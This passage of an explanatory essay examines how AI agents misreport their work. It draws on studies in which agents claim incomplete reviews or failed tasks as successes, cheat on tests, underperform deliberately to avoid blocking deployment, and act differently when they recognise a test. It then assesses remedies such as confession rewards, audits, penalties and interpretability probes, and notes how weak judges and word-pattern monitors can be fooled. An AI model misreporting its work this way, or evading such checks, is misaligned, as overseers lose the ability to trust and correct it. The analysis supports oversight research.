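Real reports mix true and false claims. Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work and found that 37% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn after being challenged, 69% overstated success.

Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five file reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service. They counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file reached the agent. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs. In those incomplete runs, they reported as follows:

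| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimed to have reviewed everything** | 409 | 53% |
| **Didn't mention the gap** | 213 | 28% |
| **Admitted the gap** | 152 | 20% |

Silence about skipped files is misleading here because readers expect an agent to mention them. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers planted, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their readers knew not to rely on it. More capable models in the same family were about as likely as weaker ones to misreport an incomplete review. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, so these rates don't describe agents' work in general.

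Advani's customer-service data allow a rough comparison with the invented example. About 82% of 9,876 runs succeeded. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, or 36%, the agent's last message claimed success. If agents also claimed success whenever they succeeded, 93% of their success claims were true. The figure was 89% for airline tasks, 88% for retail and 99.6% for telecom. The airline and retail figures are close to the 90% threshold only by coincidence, since nothing had adjusted the models to an overseer with that threshold. Telecom also had the highest success rate and the smallest share of hidden failures, the opposite of what the example predicts.

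A mixture of honest and false reports is therefore weak evidence for a hybrid equilibrium. Models may report honestly on some kinds of task and not on others for reasons unrelated to overseers' distrust. Most of Bottman and Oblomkov's training runs ended with either largely honest reports or almost no honest ones, which is what selection should produce when the reward is fixed and no overseer adapts. To test for a hybrid, researchers would have to train a system while its overseer adapts, and see whether the rate of false reports levels off where the overseer is indifferent between trusting a report and not.

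In another benchmark that Advani analyzed, agents end each task by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. Two of the four agent designs pooled, recording "success" every time they finished, so their reports carried no information. The other two recorded "success" in 76% of the failures where they recorded a result.

Newer models do better on some tests. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing a report by Anthropic, says that Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized failed coding sessions dishonestly 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. Yet Fable 5 gave misleading reports on 75% of its incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' tests. Perhaps this is because a failed test is an obvious event to report, while nothing draws attention to an unopened file. In any case, honesty in one setting doesn't reliably predict honesty in another. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model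 the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports on five models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

### Rewarding the report separately

One remedy is to remove the conflict of interest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that gives its answer and then, on request, a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed and states whether it did. One reward covers the answer and another covers only the confession's honesty, so admitting to a shortcut can't reduce the reward for the answer.

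The confession still needs a judge, which can make mistakes. Let v be the probability that the judge confirms an honest confession, and f the probability that it believes a false denial. Honest confessions earn more reward on average than false denials when v is greater than f. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that this is usually the case, even with a judge too weak to grade the answer itself. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so training favors fooling it. A false denial might also fool the confession judge half the time. But the model can easily show how it gamed the tests, and the judge can easily confirm it, so an honest confession should succeed more than half the time.

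In an experiment that supports this argument, the model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever the sentence's real length, and the judge's accuracy on the answers fell. The same weak judge graded the model's confessions, which became more accurate until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

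Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, OpenAI found that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. Most of the missed cases came from genuine confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions. A confession also covers only what the overseer thinks to ask about. On a test of deliberate underperformance, Barak and colleagues found that training seemed to make confessions worse. In most of those cases, the model confessed to giving wrong answers but not to doing so to avoid a score that would have prevented its deployment.

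The separation also depends on developers not using confessions to find and penalize bad answers in training, since admitting a shortcut would then reduce the system's reward again. Because the same network produces both the answer and the confession, training one could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids that risk by training honesty into a separate component that is switched off while the model does its main work.

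Smyth and colleagues report an earlier, narrower fix, in which OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 94% of the file reviews they didn't finish. Those reviews were possible but tedious, so training on impossible tasks may not have prepared the models for them.

### Penalties and audits

Another remedy keeps a single reward but makes false claims unprofitable. Let g be what a false claim gains over an admission if the grader believes it, and P what it loses compared with an admission if the grader catches it. With c as the probability of being caught, honesty earns more when

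c > g / (g + P)

The table applies this to four reward schemes. In each, a claim of success that the grader believes earns 1.

| Reward for admitting failure | Reward for a false claim the grader catches | Share of false claims it must catch |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 100% |
| **0.2** | 0 | 80% |
| **0.5** | 0 | 50% |
| **0.2** | −3 | 20% |

In the first scheme, a false claim raises the system's expected reward unless the grader catches every one. Even a small reward for admissions helps, but with a real penalty, much lighter checking is enough. Under the last scheme, a developer could catch 24% of false claims by auditing 30% of all claims with a method that detects 80% of the false ones it checks.

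This works only if the developer keeps auditing at a fixed rate, even when reports have become honest and checks seem pointless. Otherwise the cycle of lying and distrust starts again.

Checks can also improve the work itself. Bottman and Oblomkov compared a reward that depended on a real check of the model's examples with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the same average rate as the check did at the start. Only the check rewarded the model for finding better examples. In nine matched pairs of runs with pr below b, five of the checked runs ended at least 60% honest, while honesty collapsed in all nine lottery runs.

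Independent checks may also help outside training. In Advani's telecom tasks, where a simulated user could inspect the state of the system, agents claimed success in only 3% of their failures, compared with 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks. The tasks differed in other ways, so the check may not be the only reason for the lower rate.

Developers can also reward an honest verdict too much. When pr was three times b, Bottman and Oblomkov's two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs after training, down from 80% and 74% before. When pr was twice b, the rates after training were 79% and 78%. A system rewarded too much for admitting failure might similarly report failures that didn't happen.

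Large-scale audits probably have to be automatic, and their accuracy depends on the method. None of Advani's AI judges scored above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from true ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple program that looked at word patterns scored 0.83, but it learned how current models phrase false claims, and a model trained against it could learn to phrase them differently. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a report with the record of the work, guided by their list of common discrepancies. It scored about 93% on a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms, 13 points higher than when they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. The gap between the two studies may come from the stronger model as well as the claim-by-claim method.

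### Coarser and more checkable claims

A biased sender can credibly report a rough range even when it can't credibly report an exact value. If training rewards an agent for modestly overstating its progress, for example, "less than a quarter done" may be more believable than a percentage. Rougher reports can't help when the question is whether the agent succeeded or failed and training rewards acceptance in both cases. There are already only two categories, and the agent gains from reporting success even when it failed. There is little evidence so far on how coarser categories affect AI reports.

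The case for checkable claims is stronger. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, the model could prove whichever verdict was correct. When training rewarded only verdicts with a valid proof, the model remained 90% to 99.5% honest throughout. Many tasks don't allow such proofs. An agent can show that a bug exists with one example but usually can't show that none remain.

Being able to check a claim does little good if nobody checks it. Smyth and colleagues asked their agents to explain how they had scoped each review, and checking the record of the agents' actions would have exposed a false answer. For more than half of the incomplete reviews, the agents still claimed the review was complete.

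The evidence behind a claim can also be real but irrelevant. Yang and colleagues found reports of success that followed real edits and passing tests, although the tests didn't establish what was claimed. An overseer therefore has to ask for evidence of the exact result that matters, such as a server running without errors after a restart.

### Evidence the system doesn't write

The simplest evidence of this kind is the surrounding software's log of commands and files. It is close to an unfakable signal, because a file's text appears in the log only if the agent retrieved it. But it shows less than an overseer might want. In 18% of the runs where agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines, and an overseer can't tell from even a complete log whether the agent noticed a problem in what it read.

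Interpretability research looks for evidence inside the model. Before the reward training began, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether the conclusion of a logic puzzle followed from its premises. In ten models that had since learned to bluff, the probe still scored a random conclusion that followed above a random one that didn't 92% to 99% of the time. So the models still represented whether a conclusion followed, even though they had stopped reporting it truthfully.

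However, training had shifted the probe's scores. With its original cutoff, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the false conclusions as true, which would have misled an overseer. To correct the cutoff, the overseer needs some cases where they already know the answer. The experiment also used a small model and artificial puzzles, which are much simpler to judge than the success of a long coding task.

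Some similar evidence comes from a more advanced model. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes internal activity related to concealment and rule-breaking while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of it. This suggests that internal evidence can reveal things a report omits, but it doesn't establish how often checking internal activity would miss a false report or flag a true one. And if developers rewarded a model based on a probe's readings, training could change the readings without making the reports more honest.

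### Where the analogy fails

Developers choose what their systems gain from a report, whereas a bird can't change what its chick gains from begging. The four remedies all depend on this power. A high rate of false reports is therefore partly the result of design choices, and rates can differ greatly between developers. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports how often models exploited loopholes instead of solving the task in a test by the AI security company Gray Swan. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test measured cheating, not reports about it, but it shows that frequent cheating isn't inevitable.

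But often someone other than the developer receives the report. A user who gets a false report can't change the reward that produced it. A business that builds a product on a model can even ask the model, in its standing instructions, to say false things. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 complied with such requests more often than the company's other recent models did.

The mathematics of selection also describes averages over large populations, while a developer usually releases many copies of one trained model. Feng and colleagues trained the same small model 20 times with the same procedure. The share of puzzles it solved varied only between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. When they restarted training ten times from the same halfway point, changing only later random choices, the final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%. A prediction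 about the average run is therefore a poor guide to the model a developer releases, but the developer can measure that model's honesty before release and discard or retrain it. Feng and colleagues also made admission rates more consistent by penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior on failed answers, though this made the small models solve fewer puzzles.

Overseers may never learn whether a report was true. A parent that feeds healthy young leaves fewer surviving offspring, so selection adjusts parents' responses even if no parent ever finds out it was fooled. An overseer who accepts failed work may notice nothing, or may blame a later problem on something else. Trust then doesn't fall as false reports become more common, and the pressure that limits lying at the hybrid equilibrium disappears. In the invented example with a 70% success rate, the system could report all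 300 failures as successes, and the overseer would keep accepting claims that were only 70% likely to be true.

Finally, a model may recognize when it is being trained or tested, whereas senders in the evolutionary models behave the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them. Such a model might be honest only where honesty earns reward. Højmark and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between a grader's preference and a user's as a test, and siding with the user for that reason. When OpenAI reran more than 54,000 past coding tasks in simulation, GPT-6 Astra's responses raised a low-severity flag, a level that includes overstated success, in 13.6% of tasks, compared with 19.5% for its predecessor. But Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for the predecessor, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement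 would carry over to ordinary use. To check honesty in ordinary use, overseers need audits that the system can't distinguish from everyday work.
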